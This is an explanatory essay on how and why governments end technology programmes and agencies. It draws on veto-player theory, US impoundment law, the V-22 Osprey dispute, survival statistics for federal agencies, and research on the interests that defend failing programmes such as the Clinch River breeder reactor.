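# Can one government end a strategic technology programme without organised opposition?

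## What does it mean for one government to end a technology programme?

Governments pay for technology that private firms will not build, or not on the terms a state wants, such as military aircraft, rockets, particle accelerators, nuclear weapons and national computing schemes. They usually do this through a programme, meaning a named effort with its own budget, staff and goal. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and several space-based missile defences among the projects that states dropped. Political scientists call deliberately ending a programme "termination". Renaming a programme, shrinking its budget or moving it to another agency does not count as termination.

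Scholars were slow to study termination. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, explained that ending a policy is so unpleasant and politically difficult that there were few cases to study. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, gave three reasons why governments do it: they want to save money, the programme works badly, or it conflicts with the ideology of those in power. He thought ideology was probably the most important.

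### Two meanings of organised opposition

"Organised opposition" can mean resistance to cancellation, where people who gain from a programme, such as the contractor, the laboratory or the legislator whose district has the jobs, organise to keep it going. It can also mean a campaign against the programme, where people outside it organise to have it stopped because they think it dangerous, wasteful or wrong.

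The question of whether a government can end a programme "without organised opposition" combines two others: whether it can cancel without a fight from the programme's defenders, and whether it would ever cancel without pressure from an outside movement. The answers can differ for the same programme, because a government may try to cancel it without any outside pressure and still be defeated by its defenders.

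Some evidence suggests that governments often end programmes without a campaign. None of deLeon's three reasons requires an outside movement, though a campaign could be the source of the ideology. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas names public pressure as a factor in only a few cases, and finds cost, doubts about feasibility, political instability and quarrels inside the state in others. This is thin support, because the essay describes work in progress and gives most cases no more than a phrase, and Maas concedes that the true motive for dropping a technology is often hard to establish. It is harder to generalise about resistance, because it depends on who inside the government can block the decision.

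### Why a sole sponsor is rarely a single decision-maker

A sole sponsor is a government that alone pays for a programme and alone has the legal power to stop it. Joint sponsors pay for one programme together and are bound by an agreement, as Britain and France were for the Concorde airliner. Parallel sponsors each pay for a separate effort on the same technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missile forces. A sole sponsor has no partner to consult, but several people and bodies within its government may still have to agree to end the programme.

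*Veto Players*, by the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002), provides the standard way to count the individual or collective actors who must agree before a policy can change, which it calls veto players. Some are created by a constitution, such as the US president, the House and the Senate, and others by party politics, such as the parties in a coalition.

The reasoning is simple set theory. For each veto player *i*, let *W*ᵢ be the set of outcomes that the player prefers to the status quo. The outcomes that can actually replace the status quo are those in every player's set at once:

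*W* = *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ ∩ … ∩ *W*ₙ

The winset of the status quo is Tsebelis's term for the set of changes that every veto player would accept. Adding a player can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Suppose a finance minister would like to see a rocket programme halved or ended, while a legislature would accept halving it but not ending it. Halving is the only change that can pass. If the air force also has a veto and would accept only expansion, the winset is empty, and the programme continues at full size although two of the three players wanted it cut.

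Even with the same number of veto players, the winset tends to be smaller when their preferences are further apart and when each collective player is more united internally. In this theory, having many veto players makes large changes unlikely, but having only one just makes them possible, because a government that could cancel a programme on its own may still not want to.

A list of formal powers also omits some of the people who can block a decision. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, accepted that interest groups, armies, courts and even one well-placed committee chair can act as veto players. He gave the example of the chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, who blocked initiatives of both George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. Tsebelis set such players aside when comparing whole countries, on the assumption that their effects would cancel out over many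 issues. But he added that a case study must identify all of them, and that requirement applies to the history of one cancelled programme.

A military service, for example, is part of the sponsor but has its own interests. Hill, Glennan and Bodilly (1986), in *Obstacles to the Termination of Air Force Activities*, suggested that the US Air Force might do best to start its own terminations, to keep control over its missions and character. On that view, the service may welcome a cancellation it chose itself, even if it might have fought the same one imposed by outsiders.

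### How the money stops

In the United States, no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, which is a legislature's grant of money for a stated purpose. Congress can end a programme quietly by not renewing its appropriation. Tsebelis noted that, strictly, what matters is the default outcome if nobody agrees, and a programme on annual funding runs out of money by default. This reverses the veto-player logic, since either chamber could in principle end a programme by refusing to vote for its funding. But Congress packs many programmes into large bills that few members will reject over one item, and when those bills are late, it passes stopgap laws that keep most existing programmes going. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on appropriations, described one such law that runs until 11 December 2026.

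The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president who wants to stop sooner. Congress passed it after Richard Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money on programmes he disliked, a practice known as impoundment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal spending for Congress, explains the rules in its guide *Impoundment Control Act*. A president may defer spending within the fiscal year, but only for reasons such as contingencies or savings from greater efficiency. A president may also propose to cancel spending permanently, known as a rescission, for any reason, including policy. The executive can then hold the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session. If Congress has not passed a bill approving the cancellation by then, the executive must make the money available, and the head of GAO can sue if it does not.

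Presidents rarely win that consent. The Rescissions Act of July 2025 was the first rescission bill a president had secured through the 1974 act since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, shows what can happen when Congress does not consent to ending a programme. The Defense Department wanted helicopters instead. According to CREW's *Key ICA Concepts* (2025), an advocacy group's summary, the president repeatedly asked Congress to cancel or transfer the V-22 money, Congress declined to act, and the department kept withholding the funds. GAO's *Deferral of DOD Budget Authority Not Reported* (1991) found this unauthorised because the department was trying to replace a policy decision that Congress had made. A year later the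 department was still holding $790 million. GAO's *Comments on Unreported Impoundment of DOD Budget Authority* (1992) rejected programme delays as the explanation, because Congress had known about the aircraft's development problems when it voted the money. GAO's *Status of Budget Authority for V-22 Osprey Program* (1992) reported that the department had released the funds to the Navy by August.

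One government was paying for the V-22, and the push to cancel it came from within that government. The cancellation still failed because the president and Congress both had a say and disagreed.

A president can also use a pocket rescission, which is proposed so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Congress then has to act to save the spending, whereas normally it would have to act to end it. Donald Trump announced a pocket rescission worth $810 million on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) pointed out that the House had already announced it would be away until November. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a decision of 29 September, concluded that the law does not allow a president to withhold money past its expiry. NEPM's *What to know about the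 $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) reported that senior appropriators in both parties also objected.

The objections did not restore the money before it expired. The courts have not settled whether pocket rescissions are lawful. Steptoe noted that the Supreme Court let one of $4.9 billion go ahead in 2025 without ruling on the question. Most of the 2026 money was for services to refugees and other non-citizens, who have far less political influence than an aircraft manufacturer, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen to a major weapons programme. It does show that a formal veto is effective only if someone is willing and able to enforce it in time.

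A cabinet with a parliamentary majority can end a programme in far fewer steps. Tsebelis counted Britain as having one veto player, since the lower house can overrule the upper house, which can only delay a bill, and a single party normally controls both the cabinet and the lower house. Most countries with two chambers give the lower chamber and the government more power over financial bills than over other bills. Cabinets also decide most of what parliaments vote on (in more than half of all countries, governments introduced over 90 per cent of bills), and nearly all of them can threaten to resign and force an election. A cabinet with a majority can therefore stop a technology programme's funding by its own decision. Any serious fight is likely to come before that decision, between ministers, where outsiders see less of it.

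Each party in a coalition government can leave it, so each is a veto player even if the others could win the vote without it. The number of veto players in a country can therefore rise from one to three, sometimes without an election.

Under the same counting rule, a one-party or closed state has a single player, the party leadership, and no independent legislature that can restore the funding. That should make termination easy, but the Soviet record in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay is messier. Infighting delayed the early Soviet force of intercontinental missiles, and a committee, rather than one ruler, ended OGAS, a plan for a national computer network. Opposition is also harder to detect in closed states. Where no press or parliament records objections, a cancellation without known objectors may have had none, or it may have had many whose memoranda are still in an archive.

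### What exactly ends

A government can end a function, an organisation, a policy or a programme. *Does Governmental Termination Exist?* takes these four categories from deLeon and arranges them as a hierarchy. For example, air defence is a function, an air force is an organisation, a decision to rely on missiles rather than bombers is a policy, and a particular missile is a programme. The article also distinguishes termination from succession, in which something new replaces what has ended. This distinction helps avoid the common mistake of counting a programme as ended when its staff are doing the same work elsewhere.

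A government can stop an organisation's activities without abolishing the organisation. In March 2025 the US president ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a federal agency, to shrink to the minimum the law required. The Government Accountability Office found that the institute then stopped performing its functions and withheld the money for them, in breach of the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The institute still existed because the order could not repeal the law that had created it.

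Closing the organisation itself brings in other veto players. When the US Agriculture Department moved to close programme offices and relocate staff, a federal court in California halted the plan on 13 October 2026. The court held that appropriations law barred the changes, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026).

Ending a programme is also a much smaller step than ending a technology. A sole sponsor controls its own programme completely, but it controls the technology only if nobody else is working on it. By the count in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, states have pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nuclear weapons still exist because other states continued theirs. By contrast, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would spread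 radioactive dust over a target.

### What makes a programme strategic

A programme is strategic when its sponsor expects it to change the sponsor's military or economic position relative to rivals. A better weather satellite is useful to a country whatever its neighbours do, but the value of a new missile depends on what the neighbours have. This makes stopping a strategic programme riskier, because the sponsor gives up the capability and a rival may get it first. As Maas describes the usual argument, competition pushes states to build powerful technology even at some risk, and a state that holds back only lets somebody less scrupulous get ahead.

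Calling a programme strategic also helps its defenders, because critics find it hard to prove that a strategic programme is worthless. Unlike an unused bridge, which is visibly a failure, an unused weapon may be deterring an enemy, and a half-built one may be about to work. Those who make their living from a programme therefore have good reason to call it strategic.

Maas argues that people overrate this pressure, partly because new weapons are more memorable than ones that were never built. When a state drops a promising technology, later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked, so they don't count it as a strategic programme that a government chose to stop. Maas's own list of cases partly corrects this, but he compiled it by looking for restraint, so it cannot show how often strategic programmes end. He suggests some conditions that have helped a state to stop alone: a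 long development time with uncertain benefits, no profitable uses in the meantime, public aversion, and a single institution clearly in charge of the work. The last condition fits the veto-player account well, since there are fewer people to persuade when one institution is in charge.

### The facts to establish in each case

Five questions make cancellations in different countries and decades comparable.

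- Who decided? The answer should name a person or body with the power to stop the money, which may not be whoever made the announcement. In the V-22 case the Defense Department announced a policy that only Congress could make final.
- Who objected? Beneficiaries who wanted the programme to continue belong in a separate column from outsiders who wanted it gone, or the two meanings of opposition run together again.
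- By what means? A complaint in a newspaper and a vote to restore funding are both objections, but only the vote can keep a programme alive. Objectors without a veto of their own need to borrow one from a committee, a court or a coalition partner.
- Did the decision hold? This takes years to answer. Somebody who looked only at the Pentagon's plans in 1991 would have written the V-22 off, and by August 1992 its money was flowing again.
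- Did the work continue elsewhere? It may have moved to another agency, a private firm or a foreign government. If so, the government ended its programme and the technology survived.

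## How often do government programmes end, and when are they most at risk?

Scholars of bureaucracy long believed that government bodies hardly ever close. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to close, because it has had longer to win supporters. Most studies that tested this counted agencies rather than programmes, because governments publish lists of their agencies. The counts differ widely, mainly because scholars drew up their lists differently.

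### Why the first count found so few deaths

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that 27 of the 1923 agencies had gone. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put this at 15 per cent of the 1923 agencies, which implies a starting group of about 180. Dividing the 27 deaths by all 421 agencies in Kaufman's study gives 6 per cent, which is too low because most of the 421 appeared after 1923 and his method could not record the death of any of those.

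Even 15 per cent is probably too low, because comparing two dates misses every agency that opened and closed between them. Suppose a government has ten agencies in 1923 and closes one of them by 1973. Over the same period it opens twenty more and closes twelve of those. A comparison of the two dates would show eighteen agencies and one closure, when there were actually thirty agencies and thirteen closures. The twelve missing agencies are the short-lived ones, so the method leaves out the cases that would show how fragile new agencies are.

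Kaufman admitted that his selection of agencies favoured continuity. Boin and colleagues add that these agencies mainly carried out core state functions, which change less than the newer tasks governments took on in the twentieth century. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be easier to close than those inside a cabinet department.

### Following agencies from their creation

The remedy is to list every agency when it is created and follow it until it is abolished or the study ends. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, did this for US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the federal government's manual, which lists abolished bodies in an appendix. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gave the share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article.

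Lewis could not directly test whether agencies founded before 1946 were more likely to survive. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and just over half had lasted no more than 12 years. The group was unusual because Roosevelt's government set up many of them in haste during an economic crisis, but their record makes it hard to believe that older agencies were safe simply because of their age.

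However, some of these deaths were not terminations in the strict sense. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. He excluded agencies that had only changed their name or moved whole into a larger body, but when all three changed, some of the staff and work carried on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a new board in the Transportation Department to do the commission's remaining work. Lewis's 59 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of agencies that stopped work, and nobody has separated the two kinds of death in his data.

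Three science agencies in the Interior Department show how much the difference matters. Republicans promised to abolish all three in 1994 and won control of Congress that November. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. Boin and colleagues report that this took three months and that more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, the third target, which survived. Lewis describes both the Bureau and the Service as terminated, although the Bureau dates from the early twentieth century, so it is too old to be among the agencies he counted.

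### From an annual risk to a chance of survival

A share such as 59 per cent is hard to use because it mixes agencies that could have ended at any time over fifty years with others that had existed for only two. The hazard rate is more useful. It is the chance that an agency that has survived to a given age will end in the next period, usually a year.

Lewis's 426 agencies lived through 6,550 agency-years between them, an agency-year being one agency observed for one calendar year. Dividing the 251 deaths by that total gives an average hazard of about 3.8 per cent a year. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is

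*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With an annual risk of *h* = 0.038, the chance of surviving *n* = 10 years is about 0.68, so roughly two agencies in three would last that long. Kaufman's figure of 15 per cent terminations over fifty years is equivalent to about 0.3 per cent a year, or a 97 per cent chance of surviving ten years. The annual risk therefore differs about twelvefold depending on which list of agencies is used.

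The formula is only as good as the assumption of a constant hazard, and the New Deal bodies show how far off it can be. Boin and colleagues had 47 deaths in 1,854 organisation-years, an average of 2.5 per cent a year, so 77 per cent of the bodies should have survived for ten years. Only slightly more than half did. Nineteen of them lasted five years or less, while twenty lasted at least fifty, and the long quiet lives of those survivors pull the average down. When the hazard changes with age, the right calculation multiplies the survival chances of the separate years:

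*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

For a new programme the early terms in that product matter most, so it is worth knowing how the risk moves with age.

### Why the risk might rise before it falls

If Downs was right, an agency's risk of being abolished should be highest just after its creation and fall steadily from then on. Another school of thought holds that the politicians who create an agency also protect it, which implies that the risk should be lowest when the agency is new and rise as those politicians lose office.

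Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that the hazard of termination starts low, rises to a single peak and then declines. They imagine a politician who has just created an agency and does not know how good it will be. The agency may fail by bungling a task everyone wanted done, or defect by acting against the politician's wishes. Both kinds of event are rare and damaging, like a scandal or a disaster that makes the evening news. Carpenter and Lewis treat each as a Poisson process, the standard description of events that occur independently at some average rate. The politician knows the rate for the average agency but has to learn the rate for this one by watching it.

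Let *Z*(*t*) be the total cost of all failures and defections up to age *t*, and let λ be the cost per year that the average agency imposes. The politician keeps a running score of how much worse than average the agency has been. If the score starts at zero, it is

*S*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) − λ*t*

(This *S* is a score, not the survival chance above.) The best rule is to close the agency the first time this score passes a threshold

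*g* = *C* + *W*

where *C* is the cost of closing the agency and *W* is the value of waiting to learn more. *W* is positive because closure is practically irreversible. A politician who closes an agency after one bad year may have thrown away a good agency that was unlucky, so it pays to hold on somewhat beyond the point where the losses cover the cost of closure.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a peak in the risk of closure. Say the average agency does its patron 2 units of harm a year, closing one does 4, and waiting is worth 1, so the threshold is 5. An agency has three quiet years and then a scandal worth 14 in its fourth. Its score is 14 − 8 = 6, so the politician closes it. Had the same scandal come in the tenth year, after nine quiet ones, the score would have been 14 − 20 = −6, and the agency would have survived easily. Very young agencies are fairly safe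 because few have had time for a serious scandal. Old ones are fairly safe because most of the bad agencies have already been closed and the rest have enough quiet years to offset a scandal, and some agencies never reach the threshold.

### Where the peak falls

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a cleaned version of Lewis's data, which excluded agencies meant to be temporary. Of its 398 agencies, 227 had ended. In the raw data, the risk of a surviving agency ending peaks about five years after its creation. There is a second bump at 28 years, but few agencies in the data were that old, so it may be noise.

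The age at which the risk peaks is less certain than that single figure suggests. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for politics and the economy, two of their models put the peak between 5 and 12 years. A more flexible model, which estimates each of the first twenty years separately, shows no clear difference in risk between year 2 and year 5. Carpenter and Lewis conclude that 12 years is the best estimate. The safest reading is that the risk is greatest at some point in the first 12 years, a period that the AI safety institutes founded since 2023 have only just entered.

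The evidence for the initial rise in risk is also weaker than the evidence for the later decline. In the looser model, the difference between year 1 and year 5 is significant only at about the 10 per cent level, while the risk in several later years is below that in year 5 at the usual 5 per cent level. The fitted models provide much stronger support for a rise and fall, but they allow only a small family of smooth curves. A reader who trusts the looser model more could accept that agencies become safer with age and remain unsure whether the risk is really lower in the first year or two than in the years just after.

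A rise and fall in the risk of termination does not prove that politicians are learning. An agency's supporters may tend to hold power for its first few years, although Carpenter and Lewis still found the peak after controlling for changes of party, which weakens that explanation. They could not rule out that agencies start cheap and politicians close them once running costs have grown. They also did not test their model's most direct prediction, that terminations follow soon after visible failures. Some cases fit, such as the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis, but a few cases are not enough to test the prediction.

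### Tight budgets do not make closure more likely

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be terminated when the deficit was smaller. In their main model, a budget balance about $100 billion higher (in 1995 dollars) was associated with a roughly 50% higher hazard of termination. This is the opposite of what one would expect if agencies were ended to save money, which is the first reason deLeon gave for ending a policy and one that politicians nearly always offer.

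They explain this by *C* in the threshold, the cost of closing an agency. The government must pay at once for severance, moving staff and sometimes buying off the people who relied on the agency, while any savings arrive later. If the law still requires the work, another office must take it on. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, made this argument to Congress in 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish her department. She cited an official estimate that an earlier plan to do so would have saved only $3.5 million, mostly from her own office and staff. She had good reason to play down the savings, but most of her department's programmes would have continued under other names.

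A rival explanation is that when money is plentiful, governments create large new agencies that absorb small old ones, which then appear in the data as deaths. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, replaced four earlier bodies. After Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of new agencies each year, the effect of the deficit shrank in all three of their main models and was no longer statistically significant in one. The evidence counts against the common assumption that a budget squeeze will end programmes, but it is too weak to conclude that deficits protect them.

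### Party turnover matters more than performance

Changes of power have a clearer effect. Lewis found that having a president from the party opposed to the one in office when an agency was created raises the agency's annual risk of termination by about 67 per cent. Such presidents were in office for about 46 per cent of the agency-years, so the average risk of 3.8 per cent a year implies roughly 2.9 per cent under a friendly president and 4.9 per cent under an unfriendly one. Other things being equal, an agency's chance of surviving ten years would be about 74 per cent under friendly presidents and 61 per cent under unfriendly ones.

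Lewis estimates that the hazard is also about twice as high when one party holds both the presidency and Congress, while Carpenter and Lewis estimate that it is over 60 per cent higher. This fits Tsebelis's theory of veto players, since under divided government an agency's defenders are more likely to control a body that can block its closure. The hazard is highest when one party in full control inherits an agency from the other party in full control, and Lewis calculated that it then more than triples.

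Party labels are a rough measure of what politicians want, and Carpenter and Lewis also tested the veto-player reading with measures based on voting records. The effects pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant, which weakens the case for that reading. Lewis had found significant effects with similar measures in the earlier data. These conflicting results cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction.

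Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. A president can undo an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. In 2025, for example, the museum and library agency survived on paper.

The New Deal bodies complicate the story about parties, because 83 per cent of those that closed did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the party that had founded them. This is partly because Democrats controlled both branches until 1947 and most of the closures came early. But it also shows that governments close bodies they created once an emergency is over. The agencies set up for economic relief lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest.

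An agency can outlive most of the programmes it runs, and Lewis's data would not record the end of those programmes. Other scholars have studied programmes directly, including Berry, Burden and Howell in *After Enactment* (2010), an article on the lives and deaths of federal programmes.

Kasdin and McCann (2022), in *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, asked whether politics or poor results end programmes. They surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, then checked the answers against budget records and the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade federal programmes. The president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress affected which programmes ended, but the grades did not seem to.

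Britain has a single veto player. *The Politics of Agency Death*, a study of UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, reports that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when those agencies were getting a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close. So having fewer veto players does not seem to make the decision depend more on merit.

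These results are less awkward for a model in which politicians learn from failure if failure means bad performance that has become public. Carpenter and Lewis argue that only such performance hurts a politician, and a low grade in a budget document seldom becomes public. The British finding about media attention fits that argument better than it fits the idea that ministers read the targets and act on them.

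DeLeon guessed in 1982 that ideology was the most important reason for termination, and the statistics mostly support him, if party is a reasonable proxy for ideology. Most of these studies focus on the actions of presidents, ministers and legislative majorities. None measures pressure from outside campaigners, who may have persuaded a party to adopt a cause years before it won an election. The studies also don't record who resisted termination. Carpenter and Lewis wanted to include each agency's interest-group support but thought it too laborious for more than 6,500 agency-years. A low hazard of termination may therefore mean that defenders defeated many attempts to end programmes, or that there were few attempts.

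### How far the figures apply to technology programmes

These studies are a weak basis for judging the risk to military aircraft or rocket programmes. Lewis deliberately left out research institutions, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA. He also left out programmes and small offices that did not appear in the government manual. The 3.8 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of the annual risk that a missile or particle accelerator programme will end.

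Unlike most agencies, technology programmes can also end by completing their task. If a government builds a rocket, flies it and closes the project office, counting that closure in the hazard rate makes cancellation look more common than it is. In Lewis's data, agencies with a fixed, temporary task had a hazard three to four times that of the others, which gives some idea of how large the distortion could be.

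The learning model may apply to strategic technology programmes better than the numbers do. Carpenter and Lewis mention a new shuttle launch system as something politicians learn about through rare events. They expect the risk of termination to peak sooner where results are easy to see, and later where they are not. A rocket that explodes on a test flight gives its sponsor clear evidence early on, while the sponsor of a research programme that promises a result in fifteen years may have little to judge it by except its cost.

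Those bills make the rival explanation about running costs more plausible here than it was for agencies. Design work costs much less than building prototypes, and prototypes cost much less than a production run. A sponsor might cancel when the next stage becomes expensive, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The risk of cancellation would then also be low at first and peak some years in, so a peak alone could not show which explanation was right.

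The best-known American tally of spending on cancelled weapons comes from the Army's own 2011 acquisition review, led by Gilbert Decker, a former Army acquisition chief, and Louis Wagner, a retired general. It found that the Army had spent more than $1 billion a year since 1996 on programmes it later cancelled. So cancelling a weapon in development is ordinary, even though every project has a contractor and most have supporters in Congress. But the spending total doesn't show the hazard rate, the chance that an ongoing programme will be cancelled in a given year, and one very large failure can account for much of the total. Calculating the rate would require the starting date of every Army programme, including those that reached the troops, and the year in which each cancelled one stopped.

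## Who resists a cancellation, and what gives them the power to do so?

The people who fight to save a technology programme are mostly those who would lose something if it ended. The contractor would lose revenue and its engineers their jobs. The agency in charge would lose part of its budget, and legislators would lose spending in their districts. Few of these people can block a cancellation themselves, so most have to persuade somebody who can, such as a committee chair or a judge. They often succeed because hardly anyone works as hard to end the programme.

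### Six obstacles to ending a programme

DeLeon set out why governments end programmes and listed six obstacles to ending them. In *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*, Birchall explains these obstacles with examples from several countries.

- Intellectual reluctance: people with a stake in a programme do not want to discover that the thinking behind it was wrong, and governments do not like admitting mistakes. Japan went on isolating leprosy patients long after scientists knew that most cases did not need it, partly because Japanese experts would not accept international advice.
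- Institutional permanence: founders expect to lose power one day, so they design programmes to outlast them.
- Dynamic conservatism: a programme's managers find it a new goal when the old one lapses. The March of Dimes, an American charity that fought polio, turned to other diseases once there was a polio vaccine.
- Anti-termination coalitions: those who gain from the programme join forces and dispute any evidence against it.
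- Legal obstacles: the government has to follow due process, which takes time. Some beneficiaries may also have rights of their own. Carhart (1975), in *The Relationship Between Termination of Policies and Contract Law*, argued that people who made big changes because of a programme's promises, such as starting job training, might be able to enforce them.
- High start-up costs: the government loses what it has already spent and may have to pay for a replacement.

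Most of these obstacles helped to keep open a US federal hospital for leprosy patients, which the government took nearly 50 years to close. *The evolution of research on organizational termination* (Lim, 2021) summarises a study of the case by Frantz. Members of Congress were at first unwilling to face evidence that the disease did not justify confining anyone. The hospital was remote and its work was technical, so few outsiders paid attention to it. Its managers shifted from treatment to research. Staff, patients and neighbours campaigned together, and many patients refused to leave.

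The sixth obstacle is especially important for technology, because a half-built rocket is worth very little. Suppose a government has spent $9 billion on one, needs another $6 billion to finish it, and expects the finished rocket to be worth $5 billion. It should stop, since finishing would lose another $1 billion. But the minister responsible would then have to explain why $9 billion bought no working rocket, and can leave that explanation to a successor by letting the programme continue.

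DeLeon's list does not show which obstacles matter most or when they can be overcome. Birchall studied two programmes that a Labour-led government had started in New Zealand, one in 2004 to help local councils cut carbon emissions and one in 2007 to make government departments carbon neutral. A National-led government took office in November 2008 and ended both. Birchall concluded that its reasons were mainly ideological. Neither programme had had long to gather supporters, and the departments in the second one answered to the ministers who wanted to end it.

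### Termination as a political contest

Eugene Bardach, an American political scientist, paid more attention to the people trying to overcome these obstacles. He wrote in 1976 that termination was "exceedingly difficult", and that governments seldom tried it and seldom succeeded. He saw it as a contest much like that over adopting a policy, because people who want policy B often have to get rid of policy A first. Some of those pushing for termination think the policy is wrong, some want its money for other purposes, and some are reformers who want to replace it.

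Bardach thought that programmes end with either a bang or a whimper. In a whimper, the money dwindles over many years. A bang is more common and, as Birchall describes it, usually comes when a new administration takes office and settles a long struggle in one side's favour with a single authoritative decision. This fits the statistical finding that agencies are at greater risk under presidents from the party opposed to their founders.

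Birchall reports that later scholars reduced the contest to two variables: how well an organisation can resist, and how much politicians would gain by ending it. If resistance is weak, the organisation will probably close when politicians have much to gain. When they have little to gain, it survives precariously until somebody takes an interest. If resistance is strong, nothing changes when politicians have little to gain. When they have much to gain, the likely outcome is reform or restructuring, which lets them claim a change while the defenders keep much of what they had.

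### Why a few beneficiaries can outweigh millions of taxpayers

The two sides of such a contest are unequal because small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The economist Mancur Olson explained this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and supports 5,000 jobs. It costs 150 million taxpayers an average of $6.67 each and spends $200,000 per job. A worker would lose less than $200,000 if it were cancelled, because the money also pays for materials and profit, and most engineers would find other work. But a worker whose next job paid $20,000 a year less would still lose 3,000 times what the programme costs the average taxpayer.

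Olson also pointed out that people can share in a collective gain without helping to win it. A taxpayer who spends an evening writing to a legislator has probably given up more than $7 worth of time, and would get the same saving if other people wrote the letters. By contrast, if a contractor makes a profit of $60 million a year on the programme, a $2 million lobbying campaign pays for itself within a year if it raises the programme's chance of survival by a little over 3 percentage points.

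*Why Budget Line Items Don't Die* (Drutman, 2011) describes what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called "client politics" as a quiet agreement between a narrow interest, the congressional committee that funds it and the agency that runs it. One example is a research centre in Honolulu that kept its federal money. Its supporters included Daniel Inouye, a senator from Hawaii who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee.

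Governments usually spend the money saved by a cancellation on something else, whereas the arithmetic assumes that taxpayers would get it back. A programme's most determined opponents may therefore be people who want its budget. At NASA, the US space agency, cost overruns on the space shuttle took money from space science, which gave astronomers a concentrated interest of their own. Wilson called this "interest-group politics", and in such conflicts a programme's defenders have no automatic advantage.

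### How a programme creates its own defenders

A programme's supporters may emerge only after it begins. Pierson (1992) wrote that policies, once adopted, reshape the political and social conditions that produced them. When this creates supporters who later defend the policy, political scientists call it policy feedback.

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told Grossmann on the podcast *The Science of Politics* that policies last longer when they give organised groups a stake and weaken or divide their opponents. He said they also last longer when people expect them to continue and so make investments that are hard to reverse. A new bomber programme might begin with a few hundred designers. Within a few years, suppliers have bought machine tools that fit no other aircraft, and an air base has planned its runways and housing around the bomber. Each of these decisions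 adds people who would lose money if the programme were cancelled.

Policy feedback does not always protect a programme. Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that scholars have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited commitments can be. In the podcast, Patashnik gives the example of the 2010 US health reform. The law survived ten years of attacks, but several of the cost controls that economists thought most important did not. Its costs also arrived before many of its benefits, which weakened its early support.

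A technology programme's contracts come early and go to particular places, while its benefits come late and may be spread over everyone. Feedback therefore protects the spending better than the results. A programme can keep its political support after the technical case for it has failed, and a useful programme with few contracts may have little support.

### Why failing technology programmes continued

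In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues examined how US politics affects decisions to continue, end or redirect federal technology programmes. ("Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that mainly serves a legislator's district.) They studied six programmes: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, photovoltaics (turning sunlight into electricity) and synthetic fuels.

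Linda Cohen explained the findings in Michaud's newspaper interview, *LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. Only the communications satellites clearly paid off. Cohen also considered photovoltaics a technical success, although it had not yet created a large industry. She called the other four programmes failures because the government did not change them when research showed that the technology probably would not work. She did not fault them for failing to produce commercial products, since research is a way of finding out whether something will work.

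The breeder reactor was the clearest case. By 1975 it no longer made economic sense, yet the government spent eight more years trying to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee, with subcontracts all over the country. As the plant's estimated cost rose, the government cut back on research that might have been useful later. Photovoltaics research, by contrast, had gone well, but its funding dropped sharply when oil prices fell and politicians lost interest in alternative energy.

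Cohen thought researchers had learned from this that small projects do not last, so those who want stable funding propose something too big to stop. If she is right, some programmes are large because their founders expected somebody to try to cancel them.

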